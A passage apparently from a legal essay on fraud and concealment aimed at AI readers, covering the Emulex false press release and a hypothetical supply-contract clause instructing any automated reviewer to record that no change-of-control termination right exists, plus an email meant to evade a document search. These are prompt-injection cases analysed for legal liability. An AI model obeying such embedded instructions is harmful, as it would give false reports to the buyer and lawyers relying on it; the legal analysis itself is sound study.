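Of these areas, the law is most settled on spreading false news to move a share price, which is a form of market manipulation. Mark Jakob, who wrote the false Emulex press release in 2000, pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. US securities law forbids false statements of important facts in connection with share trading, whether a person or a program reads them. The SEC doesn't have to prove that any particular investor relied on the lie, though investors who sue for their losses generally have to prove that they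 did. A company that surrounds a real warning with true, favourable facts is much harder to punish, unless the whole report is misleading.

### A clause that openly addresses AI reviewers

Suppose one clause of the supply contract, in ordinary black type, requires any automated reviewer to record that the contract contains no right to terminate on a change of control, but another clause gives the manufacturer's largest customer that right. No court appears to have ruled on a clause like the first.

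The seller's best argument is that it hid nothing. The buyer's lawyers could read both clauses, and they chose to use software that follows instructions in the text it processes. Contracts are full of terms that favour one side, and lawyers are supposed to find them. The parties could also have agreed to the clause for a harmless reason, such as making their contract databases use the same labels.

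But the clause has no obvious use to a human reader. It instructs the buyer's assistant to report something false, and it works only if nobody checks. The *Restatement*'s test covers any action meant, or likely, to stop someone learning a fact, so the clause doesn't have to be in small white type to meet it. The buyer also isn't bound by the clause while its lawyers are still reviewing a draft, because it hasn't agreed to anything. This seems the stronger argument, especially if emails show why the seller added the clause.

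Other clauses are harder to judge. A clause that names one section as the only source for a summary may be an honest attempt to prevent misreadings, or a way to draw attention away from the termination clause. A court would probably have to consider whether the result was misleading and what the drafter intended.

The same difficulty can arise in litigation. Smith asks whether an employee could defeat a document search by writing in an email that the email shouldn't match any search term. He considers the risk small for emails written before anyone expected a dispute, since the writers had no reason to address a reviewer's software. An employee would find it much harder to explain adding such a line after a lawsuit had begun.
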